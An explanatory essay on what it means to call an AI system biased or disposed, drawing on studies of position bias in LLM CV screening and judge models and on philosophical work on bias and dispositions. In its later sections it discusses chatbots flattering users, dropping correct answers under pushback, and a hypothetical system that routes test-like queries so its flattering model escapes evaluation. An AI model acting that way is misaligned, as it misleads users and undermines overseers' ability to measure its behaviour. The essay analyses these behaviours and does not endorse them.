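# Attributing biases and dispositions to AI systems as single agents

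## What is being said when an AI system is called biased?

Attributing a bias or a disposition to an AI system means treating a pattern in its outputs as a sign of a lasting trait in a single entity. People often do this when they call a chatbot biased, or complain that it flatters them and wants to please. Researchers' institutions do it too. Columbia Business School titled a 2025 press release on how the order of options affects answers *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First*. These descriptions vary widely in how much they claim, and knowing how a chatbot produces its answers helps to tell the weaker claims from the stronger ones.

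### How a chatbot comes to answer

A chatbot is built around a language model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. Each unit adds up its inputs in proportion to the weights and passes a result to the next layer. A training program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this with a vast number of examples. "Model" here means the trained network with its weights settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where programmers write the instructions by hand. If a model leans toward the first of two options, there is normally no line of code that produces this lean, so the evidence for it has to come from the model's outputs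 or from measurements inside the network.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Given "To be or not to", it should assign a high probability to "be". The pretrained network can continue almost any text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction. Developers then fine-tune it (train it further) on sample requests paired with good responses. After that, they use people's rankings of answers to make helpful, honest and harmless responses more likely.

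The model's weights stay fixed when someone types a question, but the context varies. The context is everything the model receives before it answers: the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents, and the question. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software selects one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Many recent systems generate intermediate working in the same way before they answer.

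The selection step usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token nearly every time. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) reports some variation even at temperature 0 in all three models tested. One answer is therefore weak evidence about a model, and statements about its traits nearly always rest on counts over many answers.

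A product also contains more than a model. "System" here means one or more models together with their instructions, filters, tools and memory, and a component is any part of the system that does its own job. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) gives a design for a system that screens CVs. One component collects and prepares the applications, and another establishes who may change the screening rules. A model, with its prompts and a fixed form of answer, assesses the applications. The system records the result, and people review it before anyone acts on it. Roy and colleagues treat fitness for use as a property of this whole configuration, not of the model alone. Some other systems also have a router, a component that decides which model handles a request, so a single product name may cover several models.

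### A system that compares two CVs

Suppose an employer uses a system of this kind. It receives a job description and two equally good CVs, and it has to name the stronger candidate. Over 100 trials, with each CV listed first as often as second, it picks the first-listed one 65 times. ("Picks" means only that this candidate's name appears in the answer.)

The case is invented, but the number is realistic. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs matched by profession, for 700 job descriptions across 70 occupations, and presented each pair twice with the names swapped between the CVs. In about 30,700 usable decisions, the models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5 per cent of the time. Twenty-one models favoured the first candidate, and gemini-2.0-flash-thinking favoured the second. The research that Columbia Business School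 publicised tested similarity judgements, not hiring. Versions of ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 had to choose which of two sets of items, such as countries, was more like a third, and they chose the first-listed option 63 per cent of the time in one study and 64.29 per cent in another. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones, though Roy and colleagues still found, with four models, that the order of two CVs significantly affected which one was chosen.

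Here are four things one might say about the employer's system, in order of strength:

1. It picked the first-listed CV in 65 of 100 trials.
2. It is biased toward the first-listed CV.
3. It is disposed to pick the first-listed CV.
4. It prefers the first-listed CV.

Each statement in this list adds something to the one above it, so a finding that refutes one statement may not refute those above it. In conversation, people move from the first statement to the last without noticing.

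### What each claim adds

The count covers only the finished trials, so stating it makes no prediction about the 101st. It can still be false, because someone may have misread the answers. Models often reply with several paragraphs of comparison, so Rozado used a second model, gpt-4o-mini, to extract the chosen name from each reply, and about 0.4 per cent of the replies were unusable. The claim is false if a careful recount gives 55, but no discovery about why the system answered as it did could make it false.

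Calling the system biased adds the claim that the lean was systematic, meaning that the position of the CVs tilted the choices and the imbalance did not come from luck or merit. Some accounts of bias also require that the lean violate a norm, and this one does, since a candidate's place in the pile should not count. Luck is fairly easy to exclude, because a fair coin lands heads 65 times or more in only about two out of every thousand runs of 100 tosses. A hundred trials still leave the size of the lean uncertain. The underlying rate could be anywhere from roughly 55 to 74 per cent, and if it settled at 50 over a few thousand more trials, the claim of bias would have to be withdrawn. To exclude merit, each CV has to appear in both positions, since otherwise the CVs listed first might simply have been better.

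The claim can also fail in a less obvious way, because the first CV usually carries a label and the system may favour the label rather than the position. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model that had to find the matching CV in a list of fifteen. One fine-tuned version did well when the match came first, but the CV in that place had always carried the label "A". After shuffling the labels, the experimenters attributed much of the apparent advantage of first place to the letter. Rozado found a slight preference of the same kind when names were replaced with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", with the models choosing A in 52.3 per cent of cases. If the employer's system keeps picking A when A moves to second place, then "biased toward the first" is false, and the claim to test is "biased toward A".

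A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) separates the stimulus condition (being struck) from the manifestation (breaking). Its simplest analysis is that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held. Philosophers have found counterexamples to this analysis, but it is adequate as a starting point. The bearer of a disposition or bias is the thing to which someone attributes it.

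Calling the system disposed to pick the first CV is therefore a claim about trials that nobody has run. The picks in a batch can systematically favour the first CV for reasons that do not outlast the batch. Perhaps the operator's instructions that week contained the words "begin with the first candidate", and the bias disappeared once somebody deleted them. The 65 picks would then show a real bias in the batch but no disposition to repeat it under the usual instructions. To make the claim testable, M also has to be something like "picks the first CV more often than the second" rather than "picks the first CV", because the system picks the second CV about a third of the time.

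C is the harder part. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare pairs of CVs that were identical except that one had an extra section on activities and interests. When the instructions forbade a tie, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever CV came first. When the instructions allowed a tie, seven of the nine declared one in at least 94 per cent of pairs. For those seven, "disposed to pick the first of two similar CVs" is false as it stands, but "disposed to pick the first when it has to pick one" still holds. Yin and colleagues also found that their models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all small and by now old) leaned toward the first option when both options were good and toward the second when both were poor. An overall rate of 65 per cent could conceal two such opposite tendencies. However, Columbia Business School reports that telling a model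 that order does not matter barely reduces the lean, so at least in those experiments the tendency persisted despite one obvious change of instructions.

The word "prefers" also credits the system with something like a desire, which is supposed to explain its choices and should show itself in other ways too. Someone who prefers the aisle seat will usually accept a small inconvenience to get it, and won't normally answer "either is fine" when asked. If a system's lean disappears once it can answer "equal", and never leads to a worse choice, then "prefers" looks like the wrong word. Yin and colleagues would call such a lean tie-breaking, meaning a default rule for cases where nothing separates the options. Most of Chen and Xiao's models look like this. The models could have returned "tie" as an easy default without weighing anything, but the CVs in each pair were nearly the same, so a tie was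 also a sensible verdict.

Yin and colleagues also looked for cases in which order does more than break ties and overturns a genuine difference between the options. In their toy example, a model gives candidate *a* a value of 5 and candidate *b* a value of 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, whoever is listed first always wins, since 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5, so the model looks indifferent between the two. Temperature 1 is then assumed to add random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first-listed candidate's value. With this noise, *a* wins with probability 0.625 when listed first, while *b* wins with probability 0.875 when listed first. Over both orders, *b* wins more often, which reveals a ranking that position had hidden. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 revealed similar differences in the real models, including one case in which a CV was 1.5 times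 as likely to win as its rival.

A lean toward the first candidate can keep the job from the candidate the model itself ranks higher, but that does not by itself show that the model "prefers the first". A shop scale that adds 20 grams to whatever is on its left side also gets comparisons wrong, and nobody supposes that it wants the left side to win. The model's error may likewise lie in how it compares the candidates, not in anything it pursues.

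The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a different defence of the word "prefers". To take this stance is to predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, applies the strategy to people, clams and a chess computer that will not take a knight because it "knows" the capture would lose it a rook. He compares it with the design stance, from which one predicts that an alarm clock will ring at the set time because it was made to. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he had said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. On this view, using "prefers" is justified by the predictions it yields. So far it has added little for the CV system,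 because "It wants the first candidate to win" predicts that the first candidate will win more often than not, which anyone who believed in the disposition already expected.

All four claims are also about "it", and whether they are true can depend on what "it" refers to. Suppose the developer has the system show the model every pair of CVs twice, once in each order, and name a winner only when the two answers agree. The model still favours the first CV as much as before, but the system the employer uses does not. Something similar happened in the research from Columbia Business School. Single answers favoured the first option, but when the researchers pooled answers across many randomly varied prompts, the first option's share fell to 50.01 per cent for ChatGPT and 50.06 per cent for Llama. Anyone who uses such data to claim that "it is biased" therefore needs to specify what "it" is.

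That leaves three questions. When does a pattern of outputs justify saying that a system has a bias or a disposition, and not just that it produced the pattern? What do we learn by adding beliefs and desires to the description? And does the attribution still hold if the outputs come from several models, filters and tools working together?

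## When is a pattern of errors a bias?

The employer's CV system has a systematic lean that violates a norm, so it hardly matters in that case whether a lean must violate a norm to count as a bias. The question matters more for leans that are useful or contested, and for errors that follow a pattern without favouring anybody.

### Two accounts of bias

*Bias* (Kelly 2022) defends a norm-theoretic account, on which an objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The norm can be moral (treat people with respect), epistemic (believe what the evidence supports) or practical. Random errors do not count because they are not systematic. Kelly imagines an incompetent basketball referee. When a defender steps sideways into an attacker's path, the rules put the defender at fault, but this referee blames one or the other at random, whichever team is defending,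 so he makes many bad calls without being biased.

Kelly also recognises a sense of "bias" that carries no criticism, as a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. A bent coin that lands heads too often is biased in this sense because it departs from the standard set by fair coins.

Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson defend a functional account, which defines bias by what it does. Any finite observer has limited evidence, which always fits more than one conclusion, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. In *Varieties of Bias* (2024), Johnson describes biases as assumptions that go beyond the evidence and systematically steer a thinker or a machine toward one of the conclusions that fit it.

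Her main example is vision. The eye receives a flat pattern of light, and a disc that is paler at the top could be a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below or a flat drawing. People see a bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This is usually right in sunlight, but the opposite assumption would work better for a deep-sea creature living above glowing cracks in the sea floor. On a printed page the assumption produces an illusion, since the disc is flat. On this account, a bias is neither good nor bad in itself. Antony (2022) argues in *The Importance of Being Partial* that what makes a bias bad is the circumstances in which it operates. For example, a magician can use a bent coin without wronging anyone, but it is cheating to bet with one against people who think it is fair.

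A similar idea has existed in machine learning since at least 1980, when the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learning program needs assumptions beyond its examples to predict anything new. He called these assumptions its inductive bias. Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* illustrates this with a program that has the lengths and widths of many skis and snowboards. The program classifies a new object by finding the five most similar objects and choosing the category that most of them belong to. Nothing in the examples guarantees that objects of similar shape belong to the same category, but without some such assumption the program could not classify any object that wasn't among its examples.

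The functional account also covers cases that nobody would defend. Johnson imagines three evaluators who each reject Mary's application to study mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O professes egalitarian principles, but Mary seems less suitable to her, for reasons she does not state and that would not survive scrutiny. MatGPT is a program trained on data about which past students went on to successful careers in mathematics. All three get from Mary's being a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, but only Mr. T needs to believe the stereotype. MatGPT may only compare applicants with past students who succeeded, most of whom were men. Johnson holds that all three can have the same bias, even though the processes behind it differ. This account suits language models because an observer can attribute a bias to a model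 without finding a rule that states it.

The process behind a bias still matters to anyone who wants to remove it. Johnson's *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (2024) compares two sources of the assumption that men are dangerous, either of which can remain after the other is removed. One is a belief that men share some hidden dangerous nature, and argument may weaken it. The other is an association formed in perception through repeated exposure, and counterexamples are more likely to work on it.

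In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly replies to Johnson that many standard cases of bias are not best understood as underdetermination. Order effects in hiring offer some support for him. When two CVs are equally good, the choice depends on position rather than merit, as the functional account describes. But Roy and colleagues also gave their four models pairs in which one CV was stronger. All four picked the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. It is hard to say that the evidence left those choices open. A defender of the functional account could answer that no CV proves its owner will do the job well, so some gap between evidence and verdict always remains. That is true, but the gap exists in every hiring decision, so pointing to it doesn't distinguish breaking a tie from passing over a better candidate.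 Kelly's account easily distinguishes them, since the norm was to choose by merit and the models departed from it.

### Patterned errors that favour nobody

Kelly's definition also seems to count some people as biased whom few would call biased. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard of correctness, and so does someone who makes the same mistake every time in long division. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a referee who, unlike Kelly's, makes the same wrong call every time. He penalises the attacker whenever a defender steps into the attacker's path, and he does this equally often to both teams. The reviewer considers him incompetent but not biased, whereas Kelly's definition seems to make him biased.

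The referee is a less clear case than the mispronunciation because his errors always help the defending player. He treats the two teams equally but favours defenders over attackers, so whether he is biased depends on which comparison one has in mind. The person who says "girdle", by contrast, favours nothing. Similarly, a CV system that marked every candidate ten points too low would leave their ranking unchanged, though statisticians would call its error a bias.

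Kelly replies to such cases that he is offering an explication, not an analysis. An analysis would have to give conditions that fit every correct use of the word. An explication, a notion he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, picks out the theoretically important concept nearby and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer answers that the departure here is far from marginal. People who keep inferring "p" from "if p then q" and "q" systematically violate a rule of logic, so Kelly's account makes all of them biased reasoners. Kelly also can't easily say that they are biased only in the sense that carries no criticism, as a coin can be, because people do criticise invalid arguments.

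Kelly relies on a distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative senses of "bias" to defend his account against counterexamples. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues that the distinction does not support this defence, and doubts that the non-pejorative sense exists. Kelly responds in *In Defense of Bias* that some non-evaluative uses of the word are legitimate. Usage seems to support him, since engineers routinely speak of inductive bias without meaning to criticise anything. But this does not justify his treatment of the logical mistakes.

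Kelly's idea of symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike, handles the counterexamples better. Standard cases of bias break symmetry, but the mispronunciation does not. Kelly doesn't think the requirement always holds, and illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to choose either. An employer with one vacancy and two equal candidates also has no reason to choose either, but has to pick somebody, so choosing the first candidate once is no sign of bias. If many such pairs came up over a year, tossing a coin for each would favour neither position on the list, while always taking the first-listed candidate would favour the first. So anyone who attributes a bias to an AI system has to say which alternatives it treats differently.

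### When people disagree about the norm

If a bias is a departure from a norm, people who accept different norms will disagree about bias even when they agree on all the figures. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) compares two people at a swimming pool. Someone with a special duty to one child would be callous not to give that child's safety extra weight, but the pool hires a lifeguard to be impartial. The norm can change in hiring too. If a recruiter sorts the CVs by interview score before the system sees them, first place carries information about merit, and some preference for it might be sensible.

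*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives a harder case, in which a bank's algorithm approves fewer loans for members of an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. One person may call the algorithm unbiased because they think it should predict repayment accurately, while another may call it biased because they think it should not worsen an unjust inequality, and more loan data would not settle their disagreement.

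*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* separates two uses of the word "bias". In the descriptive use, an algorithm is biased if its predictions are more accurate for some groups than for others. In the moral use, that difference must also give people a reason not to use the algorithm on everyone alike. Calling an algorithm biased in the moral sense amounts to demanding that someone improve it, compensate its victims or restrict its use. The paper argues that when regulators or campaigners make this demand, they should base it on a norm that nobody could reasonably reject. This condition is very strict, but one can use the distinction without accepting it. A count of verdicts can establish that an algorithm is biased in the descriptive sense, but calling it biased in the moral sense also requires an argument for the norm.

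The norm may also concern a feature that the system never receives. A proxy is a seemingly innocent feature that correlates with a sensitive one. If programmers stop a lending program from using race, it may use postcodes with similar results, because many neighbourhoods are racially homogeneous. Johnson notes that removing proxies can make predictions less accurate, since they often carry real information about the outcome. Her fourth evaluator of Mary, Dr. R, looks only at test scores and deliberately avoids information about gender. If women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, Johnson thinks his method can still be biased against them. Kelly's position allows a similar conclusion, since *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* argues that a social environment can make a person biased even when everything inside their head works perfectly. The reviewer in Notre Dame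 Philosophical Reviews would disagree, because he denies that following misleading evidence is a bias.

A person's place in a list can be a proxy for race. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. In US census data from 2000, 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of those who identified as white. If an employer feeds CVs to a screening system in alphabetical order, a tendency to favour the first CV could therefore disadvantage Asian applicants. The model would be unchanged, but its tendency would now violate a norm against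 racial discrimination as well as the norm of choosing by merit.

### The swap test

To measure an order effect, researchers run every comparison twice, with the candidates in opposite orders. Suppose the employer's 100 trials consisted of 50 in each order, with these results:

| | A chosen | B chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 70% | 30% |
| B listed first | 40% | 60% |

The first-listed candidate wins 70 per cent of the time in one order and 60 per cent in the other. The average is 65 per cent, so the order effect is 15 points above an even split. Candidate A wins 70 per cent of the time when listed first and 40 per cent when listed second. That averages 55 per cent, so the content of A's CV adds 5 points. The two effects reproduce the table: A gets 50 + 15 + 5 = 70 per cent in first place and 50 − 15 + 5 = 40 per cent in second. An employer who tested only the order in the first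 row would see A win by 70 to 30 and might conclude that A was a much better candidate.

The content effect is also less certain than the order effect. A fair coin tossed 100 times has an almost one-in-five chance of landing heads at least 55 times, so A's small lead could easily be luck.

Researchers often count changed verdicts instead of averaging. If the two answers about each pair are independent draws at the rates in the table, the system names A both times in 28 per cent of pairs (0.7 × 0.4) and B both times in 18 per cent. Its verdict changes with the order in the other 54 per cent: it names whoever is first both times in 42 per cent of pairs, and whoever is second both times in 12 per cent. A judge that tossed a fair coin would change its verdict in 50 per cent of pairs but have no lean. The rate of changed verdicts is therefore a poor measure of bias, and the split between 42 and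 12 is a much better one. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the two as "position consistency" and "preference fairness".

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) scores each pair in both orders and counts it as a tie unless the same answer wins both times. In the CV example, 54 per cent of pairs would be ties under this rule, and A would win 28 per cent and lose 18 per cent.

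### Order effects in models that act as judges

Many recent measurements come from judge models. Developers show such a model a question and two answers, often from other models, and ask which answer is better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) put 21 judge models through the swap test on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for chatbots. It measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half, so the CV system in the example would score 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125 and Qwen 3 8B 0.192. The experimenters had predicted that three models with built-in reasoning (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. Larger models and reasoning models generally scored lower, but reasoning did not eliminate the effect of position.

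*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted inconsistent verdicts. The rate was 25.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4 per cent for a small Qwen model and 76.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B. The first two rates could reflect unsteady judgement as much as a preference for one position. The third probably does reflect such a preference, because it is well above what random choice would produce.

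Order effects can also be small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that, in 15,000 rankings of five answers each, an answer's chance of being ranked first varied only from 17.9 to 22.4 per cent with its position, compared with 20 per cent if position had no effect. Results may differ between experiments partly because the material differs. According to the survey on reward modelling, order matters most when the candidates are close in quality, so a comparison of two equally good CVs is close to the worst case.

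A model with a small average lean can still give unstable results. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models score answers against a written rubric and varied the order within the rubric, which should have made no difference. The top-ranked answer changed on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average lean of the models tested, but its top-ranked answer still changed on 21 to 38 per cent of prompts, because its scores for individual answers shifted in ways that largely cancelled out on average.

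The direction of the lean also varies. One prompt in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) warns the model not to favour the first candidate just for coming first. That warning would be wrong for the four models that Roy and colleagues tested, which all treated the stronger candidate better when that candidate came second. *BayesJudge* (2026) also found leans toward second place when models compared news summaries. Among the verdicts that changed with the order, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary 794 times and the first once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer order-dependent verdicts and split them more evenly, 68 to 38.

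In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary by 273 to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The newer GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, too few to exclude chance. The claim that GPT-4o-mini is biased toward whatever comes first therefore fits the answers but is badly wrong about the summaries. Yin and colleagues found that the direction of this model's preference reversed with the quality of the options. That might explain the difference, although judging summaries also differs from judging answers in other ways.

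## When is a tendency a disposition?

GPT-4o-mini leaned one way with news summaries and the opposite way with answers, but these results don't establish what it would do with two poems. Past outputs can only be evidence for a disposition, just as ten broken glasses are evidence about the eleventh glass from the same production line.

The simple analysis reduces a disposition to a conditional, "it would do M if C held". To apply it to a "sycophantic" chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear, someone first has to specify the condition C and the response M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article raises the same difficulty about "fragile". Striking a glass shatters it, but twisting or shaking may also break a fragile thing, and most metaphysicians accept that one disposition can involve several pairs of condition and response. A sycophantic chatbot might praise a weak poem,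 abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or agree with any political opinion the user mentions. A test with weak poems is little evidence of the other two behaviors unless all three tend to occur together.

### Finks, masks and mimics

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple analysis, involving an imaginary machine called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The machine senses when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live, yet it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. The machine can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of contact. That wire would conduct if touched, although it is not live before then.

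*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. Lewis accepts Martin's refutation of the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, and notes that a sensitive, fast-acting circuit breaker does much the same job as the machine in Martin's example, so the example need not be far-fetched.

A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A glass in thick packing is still fragile, but it would not break if someone struck it. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. Lewis imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who recognises the sound of a styrofoam dish being struck, comes running and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, but it is not fragile.

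Lewis's repair says, roughly, that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C held and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. An intrinsic property is one that does not depend on anything outside the thing. This repair handles the electro-fink, because the live wire would conduct if it kept its present structure. It helps less with the packed glass, which keeps its structure when struck but still doesn't break.

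The philosophers Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without packing, which is true on the simple analysis too. Lewis suspects that the disagreement over masks may be only about "styles of book-keeping". That seems right for practical purposes. One engineer may say that a chatbot is disposed to flatter but that its instructions mask this, and another that it is disposed to flatter when no instruction forbids it. Both expect the same behaviour. But neither can claim that it flatters "under normal conditions" without listing those conditions, because any case where it didn't flatter could then be dismissed as abnormal, making the claim trivially true.

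### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that making the condition more precise will not fix the conditional analysis. One of their examples is a sturdy concrete block that withstands heavy forces but would break if it landed on one particular corner at just the right angle and with exactly the right force. It is true that the block would break if dropped in that way, but the block isn't fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass is fragile even if it would survive one freak drop. One thing can also be more fragile than another, while a conditional is either true or false.

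On one account, a thing is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where a C-case is one specific way for C to come about. For example, a glass might break in nearly every kind of drop, and a block in only one. The suitable proportion depends on C and on the context of the claim. People might call a chatbot disposed to leak private data if it did so in one request out of a thousand, but they wouldn't call it disposed to flatter if it flattered users that rarely. For a forced choice between two equally good CVs, a natural threshold is clearly above one half.

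On the standard theory of conditionals, "it would pick the first CV" is true of a system only if the system picks the first CV in all the closest possible situations. A system whose answers vary at random fails this test, whether it picks the first CV 65 or 99 per cent of the time.

Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011) shows that the proportional account can inherit this problem. Suppose an object has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in any kind of drop. If a C-case is a type of drop, such as one metre onto concrete, then there is no C-case in which the object would break every time, so it counts as not fragile. Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would break" with "would probably break". Vetter replies that this may describe a disposition to have a high chance of breaking, which is not the same as a disposition to break, and that it requires one threshold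 for the chance and another for the proportion of cases. She prefers to treat each C-case as a complete course of events, including how chance turns out. The object then breaks in 99 per cent of cases, and a single threshold is enough.

For a language model, a C-case in Vetter's sense would include both the context and the random draws that select the tokens. Asking one question 100 times therefore samples C-cases, as does asking 100 questions once each, but the first method samples only C-cases that involve that one question. To learn whether a model flatters people about their poems, an experimenter needs many poems as well as many draws.

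There remains the matter of how much each kind of case should count. Suppose a model flatters the user in 80 per cent of casual chats and 5 per cent of code reviews. If nine in ten conversations are casual, the overall rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 72.5 per cent. If one in ten is casual, it is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.5 per cent. The model is the same in both calculations. The mix can even decide which of two models looks more sycophantic, as a comparison with a second invented model shows:

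| | Nine in ten casual | One in ten casual |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters in 80% of chats, 5% of reviews | 72.5% | 12.5% |
| Flatters in 50% of chats, 30% of reviews | 48% | 32% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia article raises this as a general objection to Manley and Wasserman. There are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and it is hard to find a non-arbitrary measure of what proportion of them would break it. For a chatbot, its actual traffic supplies a measure, but one that changes with the customers. A company that started selling the first model to programmers could report a steep fall in flattery without having changed the model.

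Reporting the rates of 80 and 5 per cent separately partly avoids this. But "casual chats" is still a mixed category. It might include conversations about recipes and about break-ups, and the model may flatter far more in one than in the other. No division of cases is fine enough for every purpose. The difference between recipes and break-ups matters to someone building a companion app, although someone choosing a model for code review can ignore it.

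### Does an instruction hide a disposition or replace it?

Suppose the operator adds an instruction to name a draft's weaknesses before its strengths, and flattery in casual chats falls from 80 to 10 per cent. Whether the instruction has masked the old disposition or created a new one depends partly on whether the disposition belongs to the model or to the whole system, which includes its instructions. The model's weights are unchanged, and the instruction is in the context, outside the network, as packing is outside the glass it protects. Lewis holds that two things with the same intrinsic make-up have the same dispositions if they are subject to the same laws of nature. A second copy of the weights, running without the instruction, still flatters in 80 per cent of casual chats. By Lewis's principle, the first copy must share that disposition, and the instruction masks it. But adding the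 instruction changes the make-up of the system, so it is more natural to say that the system has lost the disposition.

The comparison with packing is imperfect because a glass has an obvious unpacked state, while a language model always answers in some context. An empty set of instructions is just another condition, and the model's behaviour under it need not show what the model is "really" like. The proportional account needs no such baseline, since it gives one rate with the instruction and another without it. Combining these into a single figure requires specifying how often each condition occurs.

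An instruction can also act as a mimic. If the operator tells the model to praise every draft, users receive flattery, but the model may only be manifesting a disposition to follow instructions. Whether the product is then "disposed to flatter" depends on what the word covers. Lewis notes that breaking counts toward fragility only when it happens by a certain direct process, so a styrofoam dish isn't fragile just because someone who hates styrofoam would hear it being struck and tear it apart. "Lethal" has no such restriction when applied to a virus. People call HIV lethal even though it mostly kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections. A consumer group that cares about what users receive would probably use "flatters" in this broader way. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model or edit its instructions would need the narrower sense.

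Finks are harder to find in a model than in a system. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so a model can't lose a disposition that depends only on them when someone tests it. A model that flatters less when a question looks like part of a test just has different rates of flattery in the two conditions. A system, though, could have a router that sends anything resembling a test to a more candid model. The model that handles ordinary chats would keep its disposition to flatter and never face the test. Lewis describes a similar case, in which a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable with a spell if anyone strikes it. Lewis insists that the glass is fragile until then and that the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer.

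Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can remove a disposition. It can also leave the old mechanism in place and add another that suppresses it. Lewis's analysis allows for the second case. An object may have one intrinsic property that would make it break when struck, and another that would remove the first as soon as it was struck. He says such an object is disposed to break and also disposed not to break. Choi argues that such an object is not fragile, and several other philosophers have criticised him for it.

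For a fine-tuned model, the dispute matters less than the range of the tests. Removing a tendency to flatter and merely suppressing it produce similar behaviour on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning examples, but the results may differ in another language, in a long role-play or after the user has objected three times. If flattery returns to 80 per cent in Portuguese, the model is still disposed to flatter in Portuguese, whatever happened inside it. If a little further training brings flattery back in English, that is some evidence that the first round only suppressed it, though the further training may have created the disposition afresh. Measurements inside the network can help to distinguish the two explanations.

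### Dispositions that depend on surroundings

Lewis's principle that dispositions are intrinsic has considerable intuitive support. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but his very big brother is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt by the brother, so Lewis attributes the dangerous disposition to the brother. Similarly, if a filter deletes every insult a model produces, the politeness that users experience is not evidence that the model is polite.

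Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that an object may have one while a perfect duplicate of it lacks it. Her thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions*, uses vulnerability as an example. Something vulnerable is susceptible to harm whether or not anything is harming it, and it can become less vulnerable simply because someone builds a wall. Park contests her definition and all six examples she later gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia article also concludes that not all dispositions are intrinsic.

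Some claims about AI systems fit her description, such as the claim that a model is "disposed to mislead its users". Two copies of one model might give the same confident wrong answers about drug doses, one to pharmacists who notice the mistakes and the other to patients who don't. Only the second copy regularly misleads anyone. A tester therefore can't establish a claim about misleading people from the model's outputs alone, but also has to know who reads them.

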